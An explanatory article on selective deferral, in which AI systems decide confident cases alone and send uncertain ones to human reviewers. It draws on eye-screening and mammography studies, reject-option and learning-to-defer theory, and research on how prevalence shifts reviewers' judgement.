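# Selective deferral: AI that passes only uncertain cases to human reviewers

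## What selective deferral is and the argument for it

In selective deferral, an AI system decides some cases alone and sends the others to a human reviewer. Scotland's national eye screening programme works this way. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause sight loss, so the programme regularly photographs the eyes of everyone with diabetes from the age of 12. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called an autograder has helped to read the photographs since 2011. The autograder clears about 40% of patients, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). Those patients are invited back in a year or two, and human graders read everyone else's images. Elsewhere in the UK, people still do all the grading, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes*.

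Money and rising patient numbers were part of the reason for the change. The other part was that highly trained graders had been looking for sight-threatening disease among many thousands of patients with no retinopathy.

Before the launch, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran the software on 33,535 consecutive patients whose images people had already graded (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2010). It would have cleared 12,185 of them, or 36.3%. The screening programme had marked 127 of those cleared patients for something more urgent than a routine recall, so seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed these again. At least five of the seven agreed that 37 patients, about 0.3% of those cleared, did need the more urgent outcome, and they reached no consensus on another 27. The 0.3% is probably a minimum, because the researchers did not search for disease that the human graders had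 missed.

### Terms

The AI decides *kept cases* without human review and passes *deferred cases* to a person. The *deferral rule* determines which cases are deferred. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the AI keeps, so at 90% coverage people review one case in ten.

Most deferral rules rely on the AI's *confidence*, its own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The Scottish autograder uses a cruder rule. It refers patients to a human if their images are inadequate or show the tiny bulges and bleeds that mark early damage, and it clears the rest. The only mistake it can make alone is therefore to clear someone who needed attention. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated two-sided deferral on German mammograms. Their software decided alone when it was confident that an examination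 was normal or confident that it was suspicious, and a radiologist decided the cases in between.

Raising coverage saves more work but generally leaves more mistakes among the cases the AI keeps. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* illustrates this trade-off for breast screening in Norway. If software had cleared the lowest-scoring 55.4% of 99,489 examinations, it would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found. Clearing 70.8% would have missed 21.

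Computer scientists have long studied selective deferral under other names, mainly *selective prediction* and *learning to defer*. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) credits Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener with the standard formal version, which pairs a predictor with a second function that determines whether the system outputs the prediction or abstains.

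### What it is not

The main alternative is *full review*, in which a human checks every case the AI has processed. Most people who ask for "a human in the loop" have this in mind.

Selective deferral also differs from showing AI advice on every case. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists studies of both arrangements, including two that used the same commercial product. In one, the software marked up each mammogram for two radiologists, who still read everything. In the other, a simulation, the software cleared roughly the lowest-scoring half of the examinations, and no radiologist read those. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a hybrid system that withholds its prediction where showing it might mislead a clinician, and leaves the clinician to decide unaided. The paper contrasts this with giving the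 clinician AI input on every decision, rather than with letting an AI decide anything alone.

Finally, a person may choose which cases to delegate to the AI, after at least glancing at each one. Under selective deferral, the AI makes that choice, and nobody looks at the cases it keeps before it handles them. Selective deferral therefore depends on how well the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

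### Underload, and the argument for deferral

A person who checks every output of a system that is right 99 times in 100 will rarely find a mistake. This job is likely to cause *underload*, a level of mental demand so low that attention and performance suffer. Underload often occurs together with over-trust, but they are different problems, because an underloaded reviewer may distrust the system and still miss a mistake after hours of checking.

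Critics raise this objection against rules that require people to check a highly reliable system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, but doubts that it is enough to keep accountability intact. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the psychological objection that people who rarely need to intervene in a system lose the ability to engage with it effectively, yet must stay alert enough to step in when it matters. Its examples include coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, whose users complain of having to "babysit the outputs". The problem grows as the system improves, because if the AI's error rate halves, the reviewer has half as many errors to find in the same number of files.

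Selective deferral looks like a natural way out, since it takes away the files in which there is probably nothing to find. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People who review everything miss errors when errors are rare.
2. The AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. Reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in a queue that is richer in errors.
4. Receiving only such cases does not harm reviewers' judgement.

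The following sections test each of these claims separately, because a study can support one and assume another. In the German simulation, for example, the software correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations on data from two screening sites that the developers had not used for training. The combined system found more cancers than a single unaided radiologist (by 2.6 percentage points) and correctly cleared more healthy women (by 1.0 point), although the software alone did worse than the radiologist on both counts. This supports the claim about confidence. But Leibig and colleagues took the radiologists' decisions from the original records, which dated from when those radiologists were reading every examination. The simulation therefore could not detect whether radiologists read better or worse once the easy examinations are removed.

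In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers, which came to light between screening rounds after radiologists had found nothing. This complicates the claim about confidence because it suggests that the score is much better at picking out cancers that people also notice. The 34.5% does not measure how many cancers deferral would miss, since some of these tumours may not have been visible at screening, and radiologists had not caught them by reading every image either.

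Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Much of the Same* that work on learning to defer commonly assumes people perform equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. In their experiment with 226 participants, however, people were less accurate when the deferred cases came overwhelmingly from one category.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. It defers the 10,000 cases in which it has least confidence. (These numbers are invented. An "AI error" in a deferred case means that the answer the AI would have given is wrong.)

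| | Cases | AI errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |
| Kept | 90,000 | 300 | 0.33% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The *base rate* of AI errors, the share of cases the AI gets wrong, is seven times as high in the reviewers' queue as overall, but 93% of the answers in the queue are still correct. The *capture rate*, the share of all the AI's errors that are deferred to reviewers, is 70%. The other 300 errors are *confident errors*, wrong answers with confidence too high to be deferred, so no reviewer will see them.

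Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors, 700 in cases it defers to reviewers and 300 in cases where it is confident. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in their queue, they correct 560 and miss 140, so 440 remain once the 300 they never saw are included. Under full review, reviewers see all 1,000 errors. That leaves 500 if they catch half, which is more than under deferral, but only 400 if they catch 60%.

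The general rule takes two lines. Call the number of AI errors E, the capture rate c, the catch rate on deferred cases d, and the catch rate under full review f. Deferral leaves E × (1 − c × d) errors and full review leaves E × (1 − f). Deferral therefore leaves fewer errors exactly when

c × d > f

In the example, c × d is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so selective deferral catches more errors than full review as long as full review catches less than 56% of them.

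The condition limits what alert reviewers can achieve. Even if they caught every error in their queue, the 300 they never saw would remain. So if full review already catches more than 70% of errors, better attention won't be enough for this deferral rule to match it, and the rule must capture more errors. If the AI's confidence carried no information, the AI would in effect defer 10,000 cases at random, so about 100 errors would reach the queue and at least 900 would survive. Neither a low nor a high deferral rate is therefore enough to recommend a system. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, likewise argues that a deferral rate alone does not settle whether a deployment is acceptable, because it does not show what happens to the deferred cases.

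The catch rate might rise from 50% to 80% because reviewers are more alert when there is more to find. They might also have more time, since the same staff could spend ten times as long on each of 10,000 cases as on each of 100,000. An organisation that introduces deferral to cut its staff gives up this extra time, and cutting the workload is usually a large part of the appeal. In an earlier study, Fleming and colleagues estimated that the Scottish software would save £200,000 a year.

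Deferral also changes where the surviving errors are. Suppose that full review catches half the errors in every part of the caseload and leaves 500, with 350 in the cases the AI would have deferred and 150 in the 90,000 it would have kept. Deferral cuts the 350 to 140 but raises the 150 to 300, because no one reviews the cases the AI keeps. The total falls by 60, while the number of errors in the unreviewed cases doubles. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what the errors are, which a simple count doesn't show. In eye screening, as Macdonald and colleagues observe, mistaking a healthy eye for one with mild disease seldom does harm, whereas mistaking sight-threatening disease for a healthy eye is likely to do a great deal.

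The calculation so far assumes that reviewers only correct errors. They also reverse right answers, and at a 1% error rate there are 99 right answers for every wrong one. If reviewers who check every case wrongly reverse 1% of the right answers, they create 990 new errors. Even if they catch half of the original 1,000, the final count is 1,490, which is worse than with no review. With deferral, people review only 9,300 right answers, so the same 1% reversal rate adds 93 errors, for a total of 533.

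That favors deferral, but the slip rate may differ between the two systems. Deferred cases are probably harder, and reviewers who expect errors may see them in right answers. Suppose that reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of the right answers in the deferred queue, but only 0.1% under full review because they approve most answers with little scrutiny. Deferral then adds 186 errors to its 440, for a total of 626, while full review adds 99 to its 500, for a total of 599. Full review now leaves fewer errors, even though the catch rates are unchanged. For deferral to leave fewer errors, the extra errors it catches, E × (c × d − f), must exceed the extra right answers it spoils, which are the wrong reversals under deferral minus those under full review.

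## How a system chooses which cases to pass on

The simplest deferral rules are based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong. Others also account for how well a person would do on the same case, what that person's time costs, and how many cases the staff can handle. As a result, two systems with the same AI and the same coverage can send reviewers quite different sets of cases.

### Weighing an error against a review

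The classic rule comes from Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* described the best way for a pattern recognition system to trade errors against *rejects*, the cases it declines to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from abstaining.

Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1, and let k be the cost of a review on the same scale. If p is the probability that the AI's answer is right, keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − p. The rule is therefore to defer when

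1 − p > k

If a mistake costs £200 and a review costs £10, then k is 0.05, and the AI keeps only the cases where its confidence is at least 95%. If reviews cost less, k is smaller and the AI passes more cases to reviewers.

The rule assigns every review the same penalty and treats the case as settled afterwards, so it doesn't account for the reviewer's mistakes. It also requires p to be a true probability, but a neural network's confidence often isn't one.

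### Choosing a threshold without knowing the costs

Often nobody can quantify the harm a mistake would do. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that must sometimes hand control back to the driver, where any number assigned to the harm of a wrong handover would be a guess. Its method instead starts from an error rate that the user is willing to accept. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the exchange of coverage for accuracy the *risk-coverage trade-off*.

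For each case x, let g(x) equal 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = the average of g(x) over all cases

error rate on kept cases = (share of all cases that the AI keeps and gets wrong) ÷ coverage

In the earlier worked example, this error rate was 0.3% ÷ 90%, or 0.33%.

Usually g(x) compares the AI's confidence with a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the AI keeps every case, so its error rate on kept cases equals its overall error rate. Raising the threshold passes on the least confident cases first. Plotting the error rate on kept cases against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The error rate drops as coverage shrinks if confidence helps predict which cases the AI gets right; otherwise the curve is flat.

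Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. The first three columns below are their results. The last two are calculated from those results and the network's overall error rate.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on kept cases | Capture rate | Share of the queue the AI would get wrong |
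|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 28% | 44% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 64% | 40% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 80% | 34% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 89% | 27% |

Tightening the target from 5% to 1% raises the capture rate from 28% to 89%. But it also makes the queue five times as long, and the share of queued cases that the AI would get wrong falls from 44% to 27%. To cure underload, deferral needs both a high capture rate and a high share of errors in the queue, and with a given AI, raising one generally lowers the other.

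Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to find the threshold with the highest coverage that still met the target error rate, with a statistical margin for sampling error. The error rate on future kept cases then stays below the target with 99.9% probability, provided those cases resemble the sample. The method works as long as the confidence scores put the cases in a useful order, even if they aren't true probabilities.

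The quality of that order depends on how the system measures confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs. When they used the network's highest output score, the network got about 10% of the kept images wrong. When they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its response varied, it got over 20% wrong.

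An organisation can also fix the coverage instead of the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes maximising coverage subject to a limit on errors from minimising errors subject to a minimum coverage. A hospital that must meet a safety standard faces the first problem, and one with three radiologists and no money for a fourth faces the second. Either way, the calculation covers only the cases the AI keeps and doesn't account for how accurately the reviewers decide the rest.

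### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought the reviewer into the calculation and called the result *learning to defer*. Let h be the probability that the human would decide this particular case correctly. The rule is now to defer when

h − k > p

Under this rule, the AI passes on a case when the human is more likely to be right than the AI, by a margin greater than the cost of the human's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule minimizes errors when human time is free, and noted that the analysis easily extends to include a cost for each consultation. If the human is always right, h is 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's. Madras and colleagues proved more generally that learning to defer is equivalent to the older reject option if the human does equally well on every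 case.

The rules come apart when the human has strengths and weaknesses of their own. Madras and colleagues imagine melanoma software that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose that on pale lesions the AI is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%, while on dark lesions the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 98%. (These numbers are invented.) With 100 lesions of each kind and no charge for the doctor's time, the results are:

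| Arrangement | Pale lesions right | Dark lesions right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Doctor decides everything | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| AI defers when under 80% confident | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| AI defers when the doctor is likelier to be right | 70 | 98 | 168 |

With the confidence threshold, the doctor and the AI each decide the lesions that the other is better at, so together they do worse than either would alone. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because any threshold high enough to defer the dark lesions also defers the pale ones, and then the doctor decides everything.

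Accounting for the doctor's time can reverse the decision to pass dark lesions to the doctor. At k = 0.05, twenty reviews count as much as one error, so the doctor's 98% accuracy is reduced to 93%, which still beats the AI's 90%. At k = 0.1, it is reduced to 88%, and the AI keeps the case.

Since h can vary with anything the AI can observe about a case, the rule can also account for a reviewer's biases. Madras and colleagues discuss a judge who sets bail with the help of a risk score. If the judge is especially inaccurate about some group of defendants, it may be better for the model to decide those cases even when it is unsure. But a reviewer may have information that the AI lacks, such as the results of further tests, which can make h higher than any p the AI could reach.

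### Training the rule

In practice nobody knows h or p, so the system has to learn from past cases that include the AI's input, the human's decision and the right answer. The obvious goal is to minimise the number of wrong final decisions, counting the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the human's errors on the cases it defers.

That count is hard to train on. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal settings, each chosen to reduce the loss slightly. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. Occasionally an adjustment changes a decision and the count jumps. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes optimising this loss directly as often intractable for commonly used kinds of model.

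Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute that does respond to small adjustments. But the model with the best surrogate score might not make the fewest errors. A surrogate is *consistent* if this can't happen when the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data.

Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For a two-way diagnosis the network divides 100% among three options: disease, no disease and defer. The loss on each training case is

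−log(share given to the right answer) − log(share given to "defer"), with the second term included only if the human was right

The first term always pushes the network towards the right answer. The second pushes it towards deferral, but only on cases that the human got right. The shares have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for deferral leaves less for the answers. At the minimum of the loss, the AI's best answer gets a share of p ÷ (1 + h) and deferral gets h ÷ (1 + h). The AI therefore defers when h is larger than p, which is the rule for free human time. For pale lesions, the shares are 44% for the AI's answer and 38% for deferral, so the AI keeps them. For dark lesions, they are 45% and 49%, so it defers.

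Consistency is a guarantee about the ideal case, but real models have limited flexibility and limited data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) discusses newer surrogate losses for deferring to several experts, with guarantees that hold relative to the family of models in use.

Designers also choose whether to train the AI and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the human is perfect on a large group of cases and the AI is too simple to fit both that group and a smaller one. If the AI is trained alone, it fits neither group, but training it with the deferral rule lets it leave the large group to the human and get the small one right. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much worse separate training can be than joint training. These bounds shrink as the AI model becomes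 more flexible relative to the deferral rule, which suggests that joint training matters less for very large networks.

Joint training also has practical drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who review perhaps 5% of online purchases. Learning to defer requires a human decision on every training case, but the analysts have only reviewed purchases that an earlier model found difficult. Those records are weak evidence of how the analysts would do on ordinary purchases. A company that already defers by confidence therefore can't easily upgrade to learned deferral, and one that has upgraded will struggle to retrain the system when fraudsters change their methods.

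Leitão and colleagues also object to letting the AI specialise in the cases it keeps. If the AI has never learned to handle the deferred cases, it can't advise the analysts on them, and it can't take over when the analysts are away.

### Uncertainty and risk

Uncertain medical cases are easily confused with alarming ones. Screening software often produces an estimated probability, m, that the patient has the disease. If m is 0.98 for one scan and 0.02 for another, the first is more alarming, but the two predictions are equally certain. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) measures uncertainty as m × (1 − m), which is about 0.02 for both scans and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when m is 0.5.

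In *uncertainty triage*, people read the scans with mid-range scores, and the AI decides those with high or low scores. Leibig's simulation on German mammograms worked this way. In *risk triage*, people read every scan that scores above a low cut-off. The AI clears a patient whose scan scores 0.02, but a person reads a scan that scores 0.98, however sure the AI is. The Scottish autograder does a crude version of risk triage, as would software that cleared the lowest-scoring Norwegian mammograms.

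Chow's rule can produce either kind, depending on the costs. Suppose that missing the disease costs 100, wrongly declaring a healthy patient ill costs 10, and a review costs 0.5. Clearing a patient has an expected cost of 100 × m, which is below 0.5 when m is under 0.5%. Declaring the patient ill has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − m), which is below 0.5 when m is over 95%. The AI should therefore decide alone below 0.5% and above 95%, and defer the cases in between. If the hospital will not let software declare anyone ill, that decision in effect has an unlimited cost, so the upper cut-off disappears and the result is risk triage.

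Under risk triage, as in Scotland, the only mistake the AI can make alone is to miss disease. Reviewers get cases of obvious disease as well as borderline ones, so only some of their cases are hard, whereas uncertainty triage sends them almost only borderline cases.

### When there are only so many reviewers

The rules so far treat each case separately and don't limit how many go to human reviewers. Raghu and colleagues instead look for the best way to divide a fixed amount of human effort. If people can review 1,000 cases, they should get the 1,000 in which h − p, the human's advantage over the AI, is largest. These may not be the 1,000 in which the AI is least confident. Suppose there is time for only one more review. In one case the AI has a 50% chance of being right and the human 55%, and in another the AI has 90% and the human 98%. Ranking by the AI's confidence would send the first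 case to the human, for a gain of 5 percentage points, while ranking by the human's advantage would send the second, for a gain of 8.

This is the same as raising k, the weight given to human time, until the staff can handle the queue, as long as h stays fixed. But h may change, because a shorter queue leaves more time for each case. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by making human error depend on the effort spent per case.

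Researchers tested dividing cases between an algorithm and doctors, using photographs of the retina. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and the grade agreed in a panel discussion was treated as the right answer. The researchers simulated extra effort by combining more doctors' grades on the same image. Individual doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of images. The algorithm made errors on about 4% when it decided every image, and the best division of cases reduced this to about 3.5%. Passing some images to doctors helped even though the algorithm was better on average, because the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images and could put more effort into each one they received.

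The simple uncertainty score beat both the doctors and the algorithm working alone. A ranking based on separate predictions of human and AI error did better, and a ranking based on the actual errors, which no real system could know in advance, did much better still. Confidence is a reasonable place to start, at least on this task, but much of the possible gain depends on knowing where people make errors. The uncertainty score also identified a group of images, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, and the separate predictions raised this to 44%. In a larger caseload, the algorithm would presumably make a few errors on images chosen this way.

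Leitão and colleagues point out that when a team reviews cases, a rule that assigns each case to the most accurate person will send everything to one analyst if that analyst is the best at every kind of fraud. Because that analyst's time is limited, they should get only the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

### Recent extensions

Most earlier work assumed that the human decides a deferred case unaided. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added the option of showing the radiologist the AI's findings, so the system could decide alone, defer without the findings, or defer with them. The study used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance.

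On these images, the radiologists were right 91.9% of the time unaided and 92.3% with AI assistance, and the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time. The best version of the new system reached 97.5% and deferred 38.2% of cases. Ordinary learning to defer, without the guidance option, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

That is a very large gain from adding one option, but it should be treated with caution. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' readings into one composite reader, who may be more consistent than any real radiologist on a shift. The system also did just as well when it knew only which abnormality was in question and nothing about the individual image, so it may have learned something closer to a list of which abnormalities to give to whom than a judgement about each X-ray.

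In the same experiments, the surrogate loss with formal guarantees reached at most 94.4%, while a small network with a standard loss reached 97.5%. The guarantees are evidently not enough to choose a method for a few hundred images.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to any number of experts and sources of advice. For each combination, the system adds up the expected error, the expert's fee and the price of the advice, then picks the combination with the lowest total. It compares combinations because the same advice may help one expert but not another. Suppose that, without advice, the total is 15 for a specialist and 21 for a generalist. If a laboratory test that costs 3 would cut the generalist's expected errors by 12, the generalist's total falls to 12, so the system should buy the test and send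 the case to the generalist.

When a reviewer is new, the system has no record from which to estimate h. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a model to infer someone's strengths from a handful of past decisions, as few as 20 in the hardest CIFAR-10 test. They report results close to those of a system with complete records. But their experts were artificial, each always right on eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong on the other two. That pattern is much easier to detect in 20 decisions than the scattered mistakes of a real person.

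*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with experts who join and leave while the system is running. The system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so it makes some choices at random to learn about options it has stopped using.

A chatbot that replies "I don't know" is also a selective predictor, and Chow's rule applies to its training. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and k for "I don't know", the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1 − k. If the two penalties are equal, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so training never favours abstaining. Even a well-trained model of this kind has only a reject option, because its training doesn't account for how well the person who takes over will do.

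### The reviewer who never changes

In almost all of these methods, h depends only on the case. They assume that a doctor who is right about 98% of dark lesions stays at 98% whether the lesion appears among a thousand harmless ones or as the fortieth difficult case of the morning. They also assume that it makes no difference whether the AI would have been right about nearly everything in the queue or only half of it. Madras and colleagues model the human as a "fixed, unknown black-box". In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) complain that most methods treat human experts as "static oracles".

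The assumption makes the mathematics manageable because researchers can estimate h from existing records and then calculate what would have happened under any deferral rule. But Raghu's doctors and Sun's radiologists, like the radiologists in Leibig's simulation, were not working through a queue selected by a deferral rule. If the queue affects accuracy, h depends on the rule as well as the case, so changing the rule also changes the h on which it was based. The rule that performs best on the records may then not perform best in use.

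Some recent methods partly relax this assumption. Zhang's rule accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already had in a session, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions. Both groups tested their rules on simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed with time or workload. Accuracy in these simulations did not depend on the mix of cases in the queue, which is what selective deferral changes most.

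## How the changed mix of cases affects reviewers' judgement

Unlike those simulated reviewers, real people judge cases differently when the mix changes. When cancers are more common among the cases they read, radiologists find a larger share of them, which the argument for deferral depends on, but they also tend to recall more healthy women.

### Three base rates

Deferral can raise three base rates in the reviewers' queue: that of AI errors, that of the condition the reviewers are looking for, and that of cases people find hard. They often rise together, since a faint tumour may be difficult for software and radiologist alike, but each can rise alone. Suppose that software reads 100,000 scans and gets 1% of them wrong, that 1% of the patients have the disease, and that doctors would misjudge 5% of the scans. Each deferral rule in the table raises only one of these rates. (The numbers are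 invented.)

| Scans in the queue | AI is wrong | Patient has the disease | Doctors misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans (full review) | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Scans from a machine missing from the training data | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Scans with obvious, advanced disease | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| Blurred scans that the software reads as well as sharp ones | 1% | 1% | 20% |

Under risk triage, scans with obvious disease join the queue even though the AI is rarely wrong about them.

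Most studies of rare targets vary how often a weapon or a cancer appears, but someone who checks an AI's answers is looking for its mistakes. Applying the research to that job assumes that people miss rare mistakes in the same way they miss rare weapons.

Real deferral rules also raise the rates of different kinds of cases by different amounts. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) used software to score about 2,650 mammography examinations from 1 to 10. They estimated that reporting every examination with a score of 5 or less as normal would spare radiologists 47% of screening examinations. It would also remove 7% of the cancers and 27% of the benign lesions, some of which radiologists mistake for cancer. In the remaining examinations, cancers would be about 1.75 times as common as before and benign lesions about 1.4 times.

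Cancers would still be rare among the examinations radiologists read. In a programme that finds cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women, the share of cancers would rise from 0.6% to about 1%. If radiologists read only the examinations with the top score, roughly a tenth of the total, about 4% of those would be cancers, but the software would have cleared more than a quarter of all cancers.

Uncertainty triage changes the mix much more. If the software's estimates are true probabilities, 30% to 70% of the patients it scores in that range have the disease, however rare the disease is overall. A queue of these patients has high rates of both disease and AI errors, and probably of hard cases too.

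### The prevalence effect

Psychologist Jeremy Wolfe asked volunteers to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one, and about 40% when only 2% did, as Wolfe recounts in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The weapons were the same in both conditions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another luggage experiment, in which misses became four times as common when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

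The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Older research on vigilance found a similar effect with brief signals, which a person could miss through a moment's inattention. In visual search experiments, the effect appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they want.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an added case was out of place. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory over about three hours.

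The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

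The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways besides the share of cancers. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. They also explain that a test that changed only the share of cancers would be hard to run, because clinicians would notice immediately if half the patients on a screening list had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in only 1% of cases would need thousands of healthy mammograms.

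### Telling cases apart and deciding when to say yes

Catching more cancers and raising more false alarms may both result from a single change. *Signal detection theory*, the standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they want before they say yes.

Imagine that every mammogram looks suspicious to some degree. Cancers look more suspicious on average than healthy breasts, but the two ranges overlap. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *decision point* is the level of suspicion at which the radiologist recalls the patient. A radiologist can move the decision point without getting better or worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

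Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

decision point = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The hit rate is the share of patients with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the radiologist recalls. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive decision point means the radiologist is reluctant to recall patients.

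With a d′ of 2, a radiologist might catch 84% of cancers and raise false alarms on 16% of healthy patients. If the same radiologist demanded more evidence, the figures might fall to 50% and 2%.

It often makes sense to demand more evidence when targets are rare. In a group of 10,000 patients with 100 cancers, a reader using the more lenient setting finds 84 cancers but also recalls nearly 1,600 healthy people. A reader with a d′ of 2 who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would catch only about 10% of these cancers. Screening programmes don't want that, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Evans and colleagues suggest that reluctance to report rare things is usually a good habit but may be a bad one in medical screening.

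The study's results give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The decision point moved from about 0.2 to −0.3, so the radiologists were more willing to say yes in the laboratory. They may also have been better at telling the cases apart there, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only 50 cancers and the two settings were so different.

The larger body of laboratory research finds a change only in the decision point. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which targets were rare, mostly at a rate of 2% to 5%, with one in which about half the images had a target. Rarity moved the decision point towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but didn't reliably change d′. The shift didn't reliably differ between professionals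 and novices.

The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. But little here suggests that people get better at telling positive cases from negative ones when positives are more common. If the same applies to AI errors, reviewers of deferred cases will correct more of the AI's wrong answers but also reverse more of its right ones.

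### Reading a list that is half cancers

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how large the trade-off can be among specialists. The study used 758 mammograms from the screening programme at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. The study compared the results with the decisions other radiologists had made on the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare.

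Six weeks later, the study radiologists read the list again with the help of AI software. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Sensitivity (cancers recalled) | Specificity (healthy women not recalled) | d′ | Decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

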